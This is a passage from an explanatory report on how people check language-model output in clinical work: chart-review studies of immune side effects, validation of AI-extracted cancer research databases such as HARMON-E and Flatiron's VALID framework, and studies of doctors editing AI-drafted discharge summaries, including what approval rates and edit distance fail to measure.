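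The model rarely invented quotations. Far more often, it attached a real quotation to the wrong finding, such as a sentence about rectal bleeding offered as evidence of abdominal pain. Checking that the quotation exists would not catch that error, and a hurried reviewer who recognizes words from the chart might miss it too. The verifier also searched the notes for evidence against "no" answers and flagged 189 of those answers, but recall didn't improve.

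So a critic seems better at removing false findings than at recovering missed ones. That is still useful here because Bejan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *irAE-GPT*, found that GPT models working alone tended to report too many immune side effects and had trouble telling whether the drug had caused an event. But a critic built on the same model may have the same trouble, and *BLUEmed* (2026) warns that a single verifier can reach a coherent but wrong judgement.

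### Four reviewers and 160 patients

Lu and colleagues randomly selected 160 patients who had taken these drugs. Two reviewers read the notes without help, and two others used the system. None of the four was a dermatologist, though a specialist had trained them all. A dermatologist who specialises in cancer patients read the charts to determine the correct answers.

| | Unaided pair | Assisted pair |
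|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Specificity | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Precision | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Agreement within the pair | 76.5% | 92.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.82 |

These figures imply that about 35% of the patients, or 55 of the 160, had a skin reaction. On that basis, an unaided reviewer misclassified about 25 patients, and an assisted reviewer misclassified about 13.

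That is a large difference, but with only two people on each side, the assisted pair may have been better readers. Gallifant and colleagues avoided this problem by having 17 research staff work both with and without help, in random order. The gains were more uneven. Staff judged more accurately whether the notes blamed the drug for a current side effect (93.3% correct with help, 84.1% without). Their accuracy on the severity of current side effects rose from 76.3% to 80.9%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A stricter measure, the share of notes with all six current grades correct, rose from 19.4% to 25.9%, which was just significant.

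The Boston study used non-dermatologists, so its result is weaker evidence about specialists, who may have less to gain. It is still a fair test for research databases, where people without specialist training often do this reading.

The correct answers are also less certain than they look, because they come from one dermatologist. In *Variation in the Assessment of Immune-Related Adverse Event Occurrence, Grade, and Timing* (Hsiehchen, Watters and colleagues, 2019), two experienced oncologists reviewed the same 52 patients under a shared procedure. Their agreement (kappa) was only 0.37 to 0.64 for seven of eight side effects, including rash. They agreed on the exact date treatment began in 98% of cases, so careless reading probably doesn't explain the disagreement. A second dermatologist might therefore have agreed with the reviewers on some of the answers counted as errors.

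The dermatologist's answers at least came from a manual review. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows why that can matter. In the study, online workers labeled themes in community conversations, a more subjective task than reading charts. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone, but the same output scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

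The time saving is uncertain too. According to the article's text, assistance cut review time by about half, but a figure legend gives 15 minutes per chart without assistance and 10 with it, a cut of one third. The discrepancy may arise because going from four charts an hour to six is a 50% increase in speed. For 160 charts, unaided review would take 40 hours, and assisted review would take about 27 hours by the legend or 20 by the text. Both estimates of the saving are based on the reviewers' own estimates in a survey after the study.

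Gallifant and colleagues timed their staff from screen recordings. The median time per note fell from 428 seconds unaided to 242 seconds with assistance, a 43.5% reduction. The unaided staff used a spreadsheet, so a better screen layout may account for part of the reduction.

### Did the reviewers beat the model?

Lu and colleagues write that assisted reviewers outperformed the model alone, which they take as support for keeping a person in the loop. The model's sensitivity of 0.82 and specificity of 0.88 come from a separate benchmark on 100 patients, which the team used to choose between GPT-4o and three open models. The open models all did worse overall.

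If GPT-4o had performed equally well on the 160 patients, it would have misclassified 22 or 23 of them and had an F1 of about 0.80. That would be slightly better than the unaided reviewers and much worse than the assisted ones, so the claim is plausible. But the two sets of patients may have differed in difficulty, and the benchmark is small. If 35 of the benchmark patients had a reaction, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's sensitivity would be about 0.67 to 0.92, which includes the assisted reviewers' 0.91.

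It is also unclear whether "the model alone" means the full pipeline or a single model with a prompt. The results section attributes the benchmark figures to the full pipeline, but the methods section says that the team gave every model the same prompt and then built the pipeline from the best one. If the benchmark left out the critic, the complete system might do better without a person than these figures suggest. But the team refined the prompt over ten rounds based on the models' scores, and if it used the same records for the final scores, those scores are too high.

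The team could make a direct comparison without new patients or reviewers. The software had to produce a verdict on each patient for the assisted pair, and the team could score those verdicts against the dermatologist's answers. The same records would show how often the reviewers caught its errors. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* describes a randomised evaluation that did compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination was the most accurate, though the task was screening patients for trials rather than finding side effects.

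### What the reviewers' agreement shows

Research teams often treat agreement between reviewers as a sign of quality, because two people who read a chart separately are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. Reviewers working unaided tend to agree poorly on immune side effects. In *Phenotyping Hepatic Immune-Related Adverse Events*, two clinicians agreed on 44 of 63 patients (kappa 0.43). A kappa of 0.82 between non-dermatologists looks impressive by comparison.

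But both assisted reviewers had seen the model's verdicts. Two people who accepted every verdict without checking them would have a kappa of 1 and be exactly as accurate as the model.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often each pair was wrong together. On a yes-or-no question, when two reviewers disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If e is the average error rate in a pair and D is the share of patients on whom the pair disagrees, the share on whom both are wrong is

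e − D/2

This is about 4% for the unaided pair (15.8% − 11.75%) and just under 5% for the assisted pair (8.3% − 3.7%).

| Estimated number of patients out of 160 | Unaided pair | Assisted pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 116 | 141 |
| One right, one wrong | 38 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 7 |
| Both wrong, if each erred independently | 4 | 1 |

Assistance roughly halved each reviewer's errors without reducing the number that both reviewers made. (The estimate assumes that the accuracy figures are averages for each pair over the same patients as the agreement figures. Neither agreement percentage matches a whole number of patients out of 160, so the team may have calculated agreement on a different number.)

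This matters for any database that has two people read each chart and sends their disagreements to a specialist. With the assisted pair, the specialist would have 12 charts to settle instead of 38. But about as many wrong entries would reach the database, because the specialist never sees charts on which both readers agree.

The reviewers may have made the seven shared errors because they deferred to the model. Or those charts may be so ambiguous that almost anyone would disagree with the dermatologist about them. In that case, the excerpts helped reviewers find evidence they would have overlooked, and the remaining errors were on hard charts. The team could check how the unaided pair judged the same patients. If they also got them wrong, the charts were probably hard. If they got them right and the model's verdict was wrong, deference is more likely.

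In the larger study, by Gallifant and colleagues, staff agreement on the severity of current side effects rose with assistance from 0.22 to 0.85 in one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 in the other. (These figures are Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters.) About one in five of the assisted severity labels was still wrong, and with agreement this high, staff probably often chose the same wrong label. In an earlier trial of the software, two staff members agreed with the model more closely than with each other, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.80. Gallifant and colleagues think reviewers probably anchor on the model's suggestions, and acknowledge that their study can't distinguish better consistency from complacency.

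Errors that reviewers share with the model can be worse for research than random ones. Some studies have linked skin reactions to longer survival. Random mistakes about who had a reaction would usually make that link look weaker. But if, for example, the model tends to miss reactions in the sickest patients and reviewers accept its answers, the link could look stronger than it is.

### Separating evidence from deference

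Studies outside medicine suggest that how well reviewers catch errors depends on the kind of help they get. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to check answers that a model had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. People who saw three passages found by keyword search judged the answers about as well as those who had the whole article, and faster. People who saw a model's explanation were also fast, but they missed more errors.

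*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Warren (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found that people consulted the evidence less often when an explanation was available.

The Boston reviewers saw real excerpts from the chart, which should help, but the system shows the ones that support its verdict. It may never show reviewers a passage that suggests otherwise.

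An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by varying the verdict and the excerpts separately. Each reviewer would get some charts with no help, some with excerpts only, some with a verdict only and some with both, in random order. The researchers would also reverse the verdict on some charts while making sure the excerpts included the passage that settles the question.

| What reviewers see | If they share correct evidence | If they defer to the model |
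|---|---|---|
| Excerpts only | Agreement rises | Agreement changes little |
| Verdict only | Agreement changes little | Agreement rises |
| Wrong verdict with the deciding passage | They agree on the right answer | They agree on the wrong answer |

On some charts, reviewers could also record an answer before seeing the model's verdict. The annotation project *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this to keep people's first judgements independent. Any later change of answer would show whether the model had corrected a mistake or led the reviewer to abandon a right answer. At least two specialists who have not seen the model's output should set the correct answers.

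A reviewer who saw a verdict on all 160 charts would face 48 planted errors, because 30% of the verdicts shown are deliberately wrong. That is enough to estimate one person's catch rate to within about 14 percentage points. The estimate would probably be higher than the catch rate in ordinary use, because people miss more errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

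## Cancer research databases: approving each entry or validating the whole dataset

The Boston reviewers answered one question about each patient, but a cancer research database can hold hundreds of facts per patient, including the stage of the tumour, the start and stop dates of every drug, and the date the cancer came back. Drug companies and universities use these databases to study how treatments work outside clinical trials. Most of the facts are recorded in free text, so specialists, many of them nurses, have traditionally read each chart and entered the facts by hand, a process called abstraction.

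Language models can now do much of the work of reading patient charts. One way to oversee them is to have an abstractor approve or correct every entry. Another is to validate the whole dataset by having people abstract a sample of the charts and running statistical checks on the rest.

### How HARMON-E fills in a patient's record

In *HARMON-E* (2025), Gupta, Pramanik and colleagues describe a pipeline that fills in 103 variables about a patient and passes the entries to abstractors for approval. Triomics, a New York company, built the pipeline and tested it with Ontada, which supplies cancer data. Nine of the ten authors work for one of the two companies.

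The records came from 2,250 people with melanoma, who had about 180 documents each, roughly half of them scans. The developers tuned the system on half of the patients and tested it on the other 1,125. They treated professional abstractors' earlier entries as the correct answers.

The pipeline has three kinds of component. Retrievers search short passages of the notes, much as the Boston system does. They search both by meaning, with questions such as "When was BRAF last tested?" (BRAF is a gene often mutated in melanoma), and by exact patterns such as drug names. Synthesisers give those passages to a language model, which fills in a fixed set of fields. For drugs, the model first lists every drug in the passages, then answers a separate prompt about each one's dates, route and dose changes.

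Collators then merge the results, mostly by fixed rules. Suppose an oncologist writes in a note that a patient started pembrolizumab on 3 March, and a nurse writes 5 March in another. The synthesiser produces two courses of treatment, and a collator merges them under a rule that combines entries for the same drug if they start within seven days of each other. Other rules reject values of the wrong type, keep the latest result of a repeated test, and infer when a treatment ended from the last recorded dose.

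The full system had an average F1 of 0.93. Without the collators the score was 0.86, and almost all of the loss was in precision, which dropped from 94% to 82%. GPT-4o scored 0.74 when it received each chart in a single prompt, but that is a weak comparison. Prompts were limited to 32,000 tokens and averaged 29,400, so the limit probably cut most of the records short.

Dates were the hardest part. F1 for the date of a recurrence was 0.77, or about 0.89 if answers within 14 days of the true date count as correct. Gupta and colleagues expect the same prompts to work for other cancers once someone changes the lists of allowed values, but they tested only melanoma.

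### What a 94% approval rate measures

The team also loaded the output into a review tool, which shows each entry next to the source note and highlights the supporting passage. Abstractors could approve an entry, edit it or add one that was missing. They worked through 13,609 data points from 50 patients and approved 94.1% unchanged. They edited 1.7%, and the other 4.2% were facts the software had missed.

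So the 94.1% counts missing entries as failures. Of the entries the software did produce, about 13,040, the reviewers approved 98.2%.

As with Amazon's near misses, neither figure includes the errors that reviewers overlooked, so neither is an accuracy rate. The reviewers edited about 231 entries, but the number of wrong entries they approved depends on the share of wrong entries they caught, which the study didn't measure. The table is based on the assumption that every edit was justified.

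| If reviewers catch | Wrong entries produced | Wrong entries edited | Wrong entries approved | Accuracy before review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 257 | 231 | 26 | 98.0% |
| 50% | 462 | 231 | 231 | 96.5% |
| 25% | 924 | 231 | 693 | 92.9% |

The approval rate is 98.2% in every row. A reviewer who clicked "approve" without reading anything would push it to 100%.

The 4.2% is a minimum for a similar reason, and omissions are harder to spot than wrong entries.

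The high approval rate is also odd, because the team deliberately picked the patients on whom the software and the earlier abstractors disagreed most, which should have produced many corrections. Gupta and colleagues raise the possibility that the earlier abstractors had made many of the mistakes. Another possible explanation is automation bias, which could be made worse by a highlighted passage that seems to support the entry. The selected patients may also have been a less demanding test than they sound, because the team ranked patients by the number of disagreements, so one with a very long chart could rank near the top with an ordinary error rate.

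A useful experiment would be to show half of the reviewers the software's entry and the other half the earlier abstractor's entry wherever the two disagreed. Both groups would use the same tool and see a highlighted passage. If reviewers approved 98% of each set, many approvals would have to be wrong, because two conflicting dates can't both be right. The experiment wouldn't take much extra work, since the review protocol already hides whether an entry came from software or a person.

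The review also left out the hardest material, recurrence (average F1 of 0.84) and imaging (0.80). It covered diagnosis, staging, surgery, radiation and medication, for which average F1 ranged from 0.92 to 0.98.

Still, the review improved these 50 records, with about 230 edits and 570 additions. Its main drawback is the labour. Flatiron Health (2026), a US company affiliated with the drug maker Roche, reports that its cancer data contain more than 1.5 billion data points. Approving them all at five seconds each would take a thousand people a year of full-time work.

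### Flatiron's three tests of a dataset

Flatiron instead uses a framework called VALID (Validation of Accuracy for LLM/ML-Extracted Information and Data). *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts, which the company applies to every dataset it extracts with a language model.

The framework first compares the model with expert abstractors. Two experts read the same charts separately. Flatiron uses one expert's answers as the reference and scores both the model and the other expert against them. It then judges the model by the gap between those two scores.

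Suppose that each expert is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and that everyone's mistakes are independent. The experts will agree with each other on only 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a model that is right 95% of the time will agree with the reference on 86%. If Flatiron treated the reference as perfect, it would conclude that the model was wrong 14% of the time. Comparing the model's 86% with the second expert's 82% shows that the model is more accurate than a human expert.

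The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. Borfitz (2025) reports in *More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models* that Flatiron's prompts draw on guidelines it has developed for its abstractors over ten years. If a guideline is wrong, the model and both experts will probably make the same mistake, and the shared error will count as agreement in the comparison.

Automatic checks then search the whole dataset for contradictions and implausible values, such as a treatment that began before the diagnosis. Aaron Cohen, an oncologist who leads research at Flatiron, notes in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* (2025) that good scores on each variable aren't enough, because a date only a few days off can put events in the wrong order.

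The last part is replication, in which researchers use the dataset to answer a question whose answer they already know, such as how long patients survive on a particular drug, and compare the result with human-abstracted data or an outside source. Cohen's reasons for this step are that high overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy among patients who took one drug, and that small errors in several variables can add up to a biased result.

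### Progression in 14 types of cancer

Flatiron's most ambitious published test concerns progression, meaning that a patient's cancer has got worse. Researchers use records of progression to calculate progression-free survival, the time until the cancer worsens or the patient dies. Clinicians don't write their notes for this purpose, and the documents in one chart may contradict each other. Flatiron's abstractors record a progression only if the treating clinician, not just a radiologist, says that the cancer progressed or comments on a scan that suggests it.

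In *Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events* (2025), Flatiron Health used a model from Anthropic to extract cancer progressions and their dates from patient charts covering 14 types of cancer. The company scored the model and an expert abstractor against a second expert's reading of the same charts. Flatiron Health (2025) announced that the model and the abstractor had similar F1 scores and led to nearly identical estimates of progression-free survival. The announcement doesn't give the F1 scores, so it is hard to judge how similar they were.

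The model did less well on endometrial cancer, melanoma and liver cancer. Borfitz reports that it had trouble distinguishing tests done when a patient was first diagnosed with advanced disease from signs of early progression. A scan that shows new tumours could be either. Cohen told Borfitz that people and models tend to struggle with the same cases, and that Flatiron used the findings to give both better instructions.

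A related Flatiron study checked whether accuracy differed between groups of patients. For breast cancer and its spread, the model missed a larger share of cases among patients aged 75 and over than among younger ones. Incomplete charts may be part of the cause. Cohen gives the example of older patients who spend the winter in Florida and see a different doctor there, so their usual clinic lacks some of their records.

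### The 2026 prostate cancer datasets

Flatiron has since applied all three parts of VALID to prostate cancer. *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer...* (Ward, Qian and colleagues, 2026) covers patients in the United States, and *Extending the Validation of Accuracy for Large Language Model...* (Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues, 2026) covers patients in the UK.

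| | US dataset | UK dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 373,524 | 13,901 |
| Patients whose charts two people abstracted | 349 to 500, depending on the variable | 587 |
| F1 gap between model and abstractor, first diagnosis and its date | 2.1 points | up to 2.6 points |
| F1 gap, diagnosis of spread and its date | 2.1 points | up to 2.3 points |
| Median survival on one class of hormone-blocking drugs, model's data | 25.3 months | 44.8 months |
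| The same, abstractors' data | 24.4 months | 42.3 months |

(The two countries' survival figures aren't comparable, because the studies chose patients differently. The UK study also accepted dates within 30 days of the reference.)

These gaps are small. Hankinson (2026) goes further in *High-quality, validated AI-enabled research*, calling the US survival results "clinically interchangeable". She and all the researchers on both studies work for Flatiron.

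The most persuasive comparison is with England's or the wider UK's official statistics, since Flatiron's guidelines had no part in producing those.

One-year survival for the most advanced stage is 84.3% in the national cancer registry and 85.4% in the model's data. In the registry, 16.4% of men diagnosed in 2021 already had cancer that had spread, compared with 18.6% in the model's data. The second gap is larger and could reflect either errors or a different mix of hospitals.

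Flatiron can estimate average accuracy from a sample of 500 charts but can learn little about rare errors. If an error affects one patient in a thousand, the sample has a 61% chance of including no cases. That error would affect about 370 people in the US dataset.

### A university database with lighter checks

Few universities could afford to have two experts abstract hundreds of charts for every new variable. The urology department at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where staff had fallen behind with manual entry, has built a cheaper pipeline for its research database. *Development and Validation of a Generative Artificial Intelligence-Based Pipeline* (Carlisle, Pace and colleagues, 2026) describes running it on 1,800 prostate MRI reports.

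The software puts a whole report into a prompt with instructions for 16 fields, such as prostate volume, and sends it to GPT-4. It needs no retrieval because the reports are short. The software then checks that the answer fits a predefined format and writes it to the database. The run took about four and a half hours and cost less than one cent per report.

The pipeline had a "100% completion rate", which means that it processed every report, not that the answers were correct. The format check wouldn't detect the error if the model copied a volume of 40 ml as 400.

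Carlisle and colleagues deliberately didn't test accuracy on these reports. They rely on two earlier studies by the same group, which compared the model's answers with manual abstraction. In one study of 424 reports, the median accuracy per field was 98.1%. If accuracy were 98.1% in all 16 fields and errors were independent, about a quarter of reports would contain at least one error, and the 1,800 reports would contain about 550 errors in total.

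Researchers can check for errors in the extracted values on a review screen that compares them with the source report and any earlier manual entries. The database also stores the prompts and logs each extraction, which helps auditors. The review is optional, but Carlisle and colleagues say critical data points still need human validation.

MRI reports are also relatively easy to extract data from. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues worked with seven cancer research teams at UCSF and Stanford on 14 extraction tasks. Only two tasks went smoothly. The clinicians knew which notes to trust and how to handle conflicting ones, but had trouble putting that knowledge into a prompt. They also wanted to spot-check results as they went, because labelling a full test set took too long. One of the researchers, Anobel Odisho, also worked on the urology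 pipeline.

### One wrong entry and eight thousand

An invented database of 100,000 people with advanced melanoma shows how the two approaches fail. The true median progression-free survival is 6 months.

A clerk has filed someone else's scan in one patient's chart, and the model records a progression that never happened. For 8% of patients, the model also makes the mistake that Flatiron found, recording the scans from their first diagnosis of advanced disease as a progression.

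| Check | The misfiled scan | The 8,000 early scans |
|---|---|---|
| An abstractor approves each entry | Catches it if the abstractor notices the wrong name | May approve nearly all of them, since a real report of new tumours supports each one |
| Two experts abstract 500 charts | Has a 0.5% chance of including this patient | Finds about 40 cases, unless the experts make the same mistake |
| Automatic plausibility checks | Find nothing unusual | Find a cluster of very early progressions, if someone wrote a rule for it |
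| Replication of known survival | Median stays at 6 months | Median falls to about 5.3 months |

(The last figure assumes that patients otherwise progress at a steady rate.)

A single misfiled scan makes no difference to a study of 100,000 patients. But researchers also use large databases to find small groups, such as people with a rare mutation who took a new drug. If the group has only twelve patients, wrongly recording that one patient's cancer progressed could change the conclusion.

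Checks on a whole dataset can miss individual wrong entries. In the UK prostate data, 0.3% of men whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis had surgery to remove the prostate. Surgeons rarely operate in that situation, so Lhoste and colleagues took the low figure as a good sign. If the 2021 share of men whose cancer had spread applies to the whole dataset, 0.3% is about eight men. The percentage can't distinguish unusual operations from wrong entries, but someone could check those eight charts with far less work than approving every entry.

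Ontada, which helped test HARMON-E, also checks whole datasets. *Enhancing Real-World Data (RWD) Quality* (2026) describes 26 automatic checks on data from 4,578 myeloma patients. Ten checks found discrepancies, but only the two that affected more than 1% of patients required additional expert review. A discrepancy could therefore affect 45 patients without receiving that review.

Reviewers of single entries have the opposite problem. They can miss an error that recurs across charts because it looks reasonable in each one. Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help, as the shared errors in the Boston study of skin reactions suggest.

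Both approaches can miss some gaps. Flatiron's rule that a clinician must have written about a progression works poorly for prostate cancer, where a rising level of PSA, a protein in the blood, often means the disease is getting worse. Magee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Customization of a Large Language Model Approach to Capture PSA and Imaging...*, added PSA results to the method. Depending on the stage of treatment, 20% to 36% of patients had at least one progression that appeared only in their PSA results.

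Under the old rule, an abstractor approving entries would have had no reason to object, because a clinician's note supported every recorded progression. Two experts following the rule would have agreed with the model, and a replication against their data would have matched. It took people who knew the disease to question the rule. Even they can't count every PSA rise as a missed progression, because a change of treatment or death followed only 23% to 33% of the PSA-only events, compared with 41% to 57% of those that clinicians had documented.

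## Hospital discharge summaries: what happens when doctors edit a draft

When an abstractor reviews a database entry, the software can record whether she approved it, changed it or added something. A discharge summary, by contrast, is continuous prose, and a doctor who reviews a draft may fix one comma or rewrite the page. A hospital that keeps both versions can measure the extent of the edits, but this doesn't show how well the doctor checked the draft.

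Most studies look at one part of the summary, the hospital course, which covers why the patient came in, what the team found and did, and how the stay ended. Small, Austrian and colleagues tested a tool that drafts this part at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York (*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, 2025). Epic, which makes the group's record software, had built the tool into that software.

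### Summaries of summaries

The tool used models from 2023, which could read only a limited amount of text at once, often too little for all the notes from a stay of several days. It therefore worked in layers:

1. GPT-3.5 summarised each note longer than 500 characters.
2. GPT-4 merged these into one summary per day.
3. GPT-4 compared each day's summary with the previous day's and listed what had changed.
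4. GPT-4 wrote the hospital course from the summarised admission note, the first day's summary and the lists of changes.

The model therefore wrote the final text from other models' summaries of the notes. According to Small and colleagues, this often put events in the wrong order. They don't trace the cause, but the third step suggests a possible one.

Suppose the team doubled the heart-failure patient's furosemide on Tuesday, and a blood test on Wednesday showed that her kidneys were working less well. If Tuesday's summary leaves out the new dose and Wednesday's includes it, the comparison lists the dose and the test result as new on the same day. The final text may then reverse the order and say that the team raised her furosemide after her kidney function fell. The higher dose may have caused the decline, but a family doctor who reads the events in the wrong order has less reason to suspect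 it.

This kind of error is hard to spot because the chart supports both facts. To find it, a doctor would have to compare the dates of two notes.

Newer models can read far more text at once, so Epic no longer needs the layers. Dates can still cause trouble. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, which tested a small model, 15 surgeons made 150 assessments and gave the lowest score for correctness 17 times. Fourteen of those scores involved what at first looked like errors in the number of days since surgery.

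### Ten minutes with the chart, three with the text

The NYU team chose 100 general medicine stays of four to eight days. For each stay, it had the tool's draft and the text the patient's own clinicians had written. Ten residents, doctors in training, edited both. They had ten minutes to read the chart and three minutes to edit each text, and nobody told them whether it came from the tool or the clinicians.

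They aimed for a complete, concise and cohesive text free of "confabulations", which here covers hallucinations and other false entries. Eight attendings (senior doctors) then compared the edited versions, with two judging each pair, for a total of 200 comparisons.

| Average per text | Model's draft | Clinicians' text |
|---|---|---|
| Words before editing | 282 | 226 |
| Words after editing | 237 | 207 |
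| Share of the text changed | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |

The attendings found the edited drafts more complete. However, when they judged which text was freer of false statements, they preferred the clinicians' in 52 comparisons and the model's in 19, and saw no difference in the other 129. Their preference for the clinicians' text was usually slight. They attributed many of the false statements in the drafts to awkward wording and events in the wrong order.

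Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. They acknowledge that three minutes may have been too short, which would have inflated the number of errors residents left in.

The study also can't show why more false statements remained in the drafts after editing. The attendings rated only the edited texts, so nobody knows how many errors each text contained before. The residents may have trusted the drafts too much, or the drafts may have started with more errors and the residents caught the same share in both sets of texts.

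### Errors before anyone edits

Three comparisons of unedited drafts with doctors' own texts help to separate those explanations.

In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 attending physicians counted the errors in 100 pairs of summaries from UCSF without knowing which were written by physicians and which by a model. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), doctors in Groningen, the Netherlands, rated 292 pairs. The AI-generated drafts came from an Epic tool that used GPT-4o and could usually read all the notes at once.

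Imperial College London had 12 doctors assess summaries of 1,294 hospital stays without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4o mini wrote about half of the summaries, and clinicians wrote the rest. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) gives the scores for potential harm.

| | Model's draft | Doctors' text |
|---|---|---|
| UCSF: errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| UCSF: errors that could cause permanent harm or worse, per 100 summaries | 6 | 5 |
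| Groningen: both raters would trust it | 85.3% | 95.5% |
| Groningen: neither rater would trust it | 3.1% | 0% |
| London: ready to sign with minor changes at most | 92% | 70% |
| London: clinical summary scored 3 or more for potential harm | 26.2% | 45.1% |

If the NYU texts differed in number of errors as much as the UCSF ones, residents who caught the same share of errors in both kinds of text would still have left 60% more errors in the drafts. So automation bias may have contributed to the NYU result, but it isn't needed to explain it.

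Based on the UCSF figures, a doctor would have to remove 37% of the errors in a model's draft, and introduce none, to match the number in a physician's own summary. Most of the extra errors in the drafts were minor, since the drafts and the physicians' summaries had almost the same number of serious ones.

The raters in Groningen scored the two kinds of text about equally for correctness and reported no hallucinations in the drafts. But they didn't have the charts, so the finding is better evidence of how the drafts read than of whether they were true. If a draft had mentioned a cardiology appointment that nobody had booked, the raters would probably have had no reason to doubt it.

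The drafts in Groningen were also less complete than the physicians' letters, the opposite of the NYU result. The Groningen drafts averaged 124 words and NYU's unedited drafts averaged 282, while doctors in both places wrote a little over 200. Completeness may therefore depend heavily on how long and detailed a hospital asks the drafts to be. Twenty of the Groningen drafts scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, and nine of those lacked the plan for managing the patient's condition.

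The London result is the most favourable to the model, and its assessors did have the full records. They judged that only 8% of the drafts needed more than minor changes before signing, yet they gave 26.2% a score of 3 or more for potential harm. By their judgement, then, at least 18% of the drafts needed only minor changes but were potentially harmful as written. A minor change may remove the danger, but the signing doctor has to know which change to make.

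The doctors' own texts also varied in quality. In Groningen, both raters trusted nearly every physician's letter, while the London assessors wanted more than minor changes to 30% of the clinicians' summaries. A model can look much better or worse depending on which doctors it is compared with. The London study also compared summaries of different patients, whereas the other two studies each compared two summaries of the same stay.

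Errors may also be more common in some parts of a summary than in others. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 emergency visits at UCSF. GPT-4 hallucinated in 42% of the summaries, most often in the plan section, which the next doctor acts on. A third of its summaries were free of errors, compared with a tenth of those by GPT-3.5, the model in the first layer of NYU's tool.

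Current models probably make fewer errors than any of these.

### What edit distance measures

Small and colleagues measured editing with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. They divided this by the length of the longer version to get the figures of 31.5% and 44.8%.

Changing "stop apixaban" to "start apixaban" takes three single-character edits, or 0.15% of a 2,000-character draft. Apixaban prevents blood clots, so the correction might prevent a stroke. Deleting "She remained comfortable throughout her stay." takes 45 edits and probably makes no difference to the patient's care.

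The team also tried to measure changes in meaning by comparing the two versions with a method similar to GSK's distance check. This "semantic change" was 2.4% for the drafts and 4.9% for the clinicians' texts.

In the paper's example of how the measure works, notes about pneumonia and influenza are more alike than notes about pneumonia and knee replacement. This makes sense for sorting documents by topic, but correcting a false diagnosis of influenza to pneumonia could then count as a small change.

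Small and colleagues interpret the lighter editing of the drafts as a sign of higher quality. The details support them on completeness, because residents added much more to the clinicians' texts than to the drafts. The case is weaker on accuracy, because residents removed twice as many characters from the drafts as they added, so much of their work may have been trimming. A resident who trusts a fluent draft too readily will also edit it less.

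The drafts' greater length also accounts for part of the gap. Residents made an average of 617 character edits to a draft and 782 to a clinician's text, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

Edit distance is more informative at the extremes. A doctor who signs a long draft unchanged ten seconds after opening it can't have compared it with the chart. If one department rewrites most of every draft, the template probably doesn't suit its patients. But when a doctor changes 20% of a draft, the figure alone doesn't show whether the doctor made careful corrections or just preferred shorter sentences.

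### What doctors caught in a children's emergency department

To measure how well doctors check a draft, researchers have to find the errors in it and see which ones remain in the signed version. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes an October 2026 preprint that reports such counts.

The researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to two groups. For one group, staff prepared the discharge documents from a standard template. For the other, an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers drafted them. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them in the model group.

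| Type of error | In the drafts | Caught by doctors | Catch rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 82% (61% to 93%) |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 27% (13% to 48%) |

(The intervals assume that doctors caught or missed each error independently.)

Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%), but 16 wrong expansions still went into the final records. A hospital that tracked only the editing rate would miss these errors and might take the high rate as a sign of careful review.

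Doctors caught 24 of the 44 errors across both types, or 55%, but this overall rate depends on the mix of errors as well as on how well doctors check. If a later model made fewer unsupported additions but just as many mistakes with abbreviations, the rate would fall even if the doctors checked exactly as before.

The gap may exist because a doctor who has just seen a child knows that nobody arranged a follow-up visit, and so notices an invented one. A wrongly expanded abbreviation may be harder to notice because it comes from something a clinician did write. For example, "NAD" can mean "no abnormality detected" or "no acute distress". A doctor who reads the wrong expansion may assume that it matches the original, and a link to the source would show only the letters "NAD".

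Raters judged none of the discrepancies in the doctors' final records to be seriously consequential, but with only 58 drafts, the true rate of serious discrepancies could still be as high as 5%. Families in the two groups understood the discharge information about equally well. The trial took place at one hospital and didn't follow the children's health.

### Edited notes that scored below the drafts

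Editing can also make a draft worse. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency doctors in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases without help. After an hour's break, they edited drafts for the same cases from a small model that ran inside the hospital.

Three other emergency doctors then rated all the versions from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

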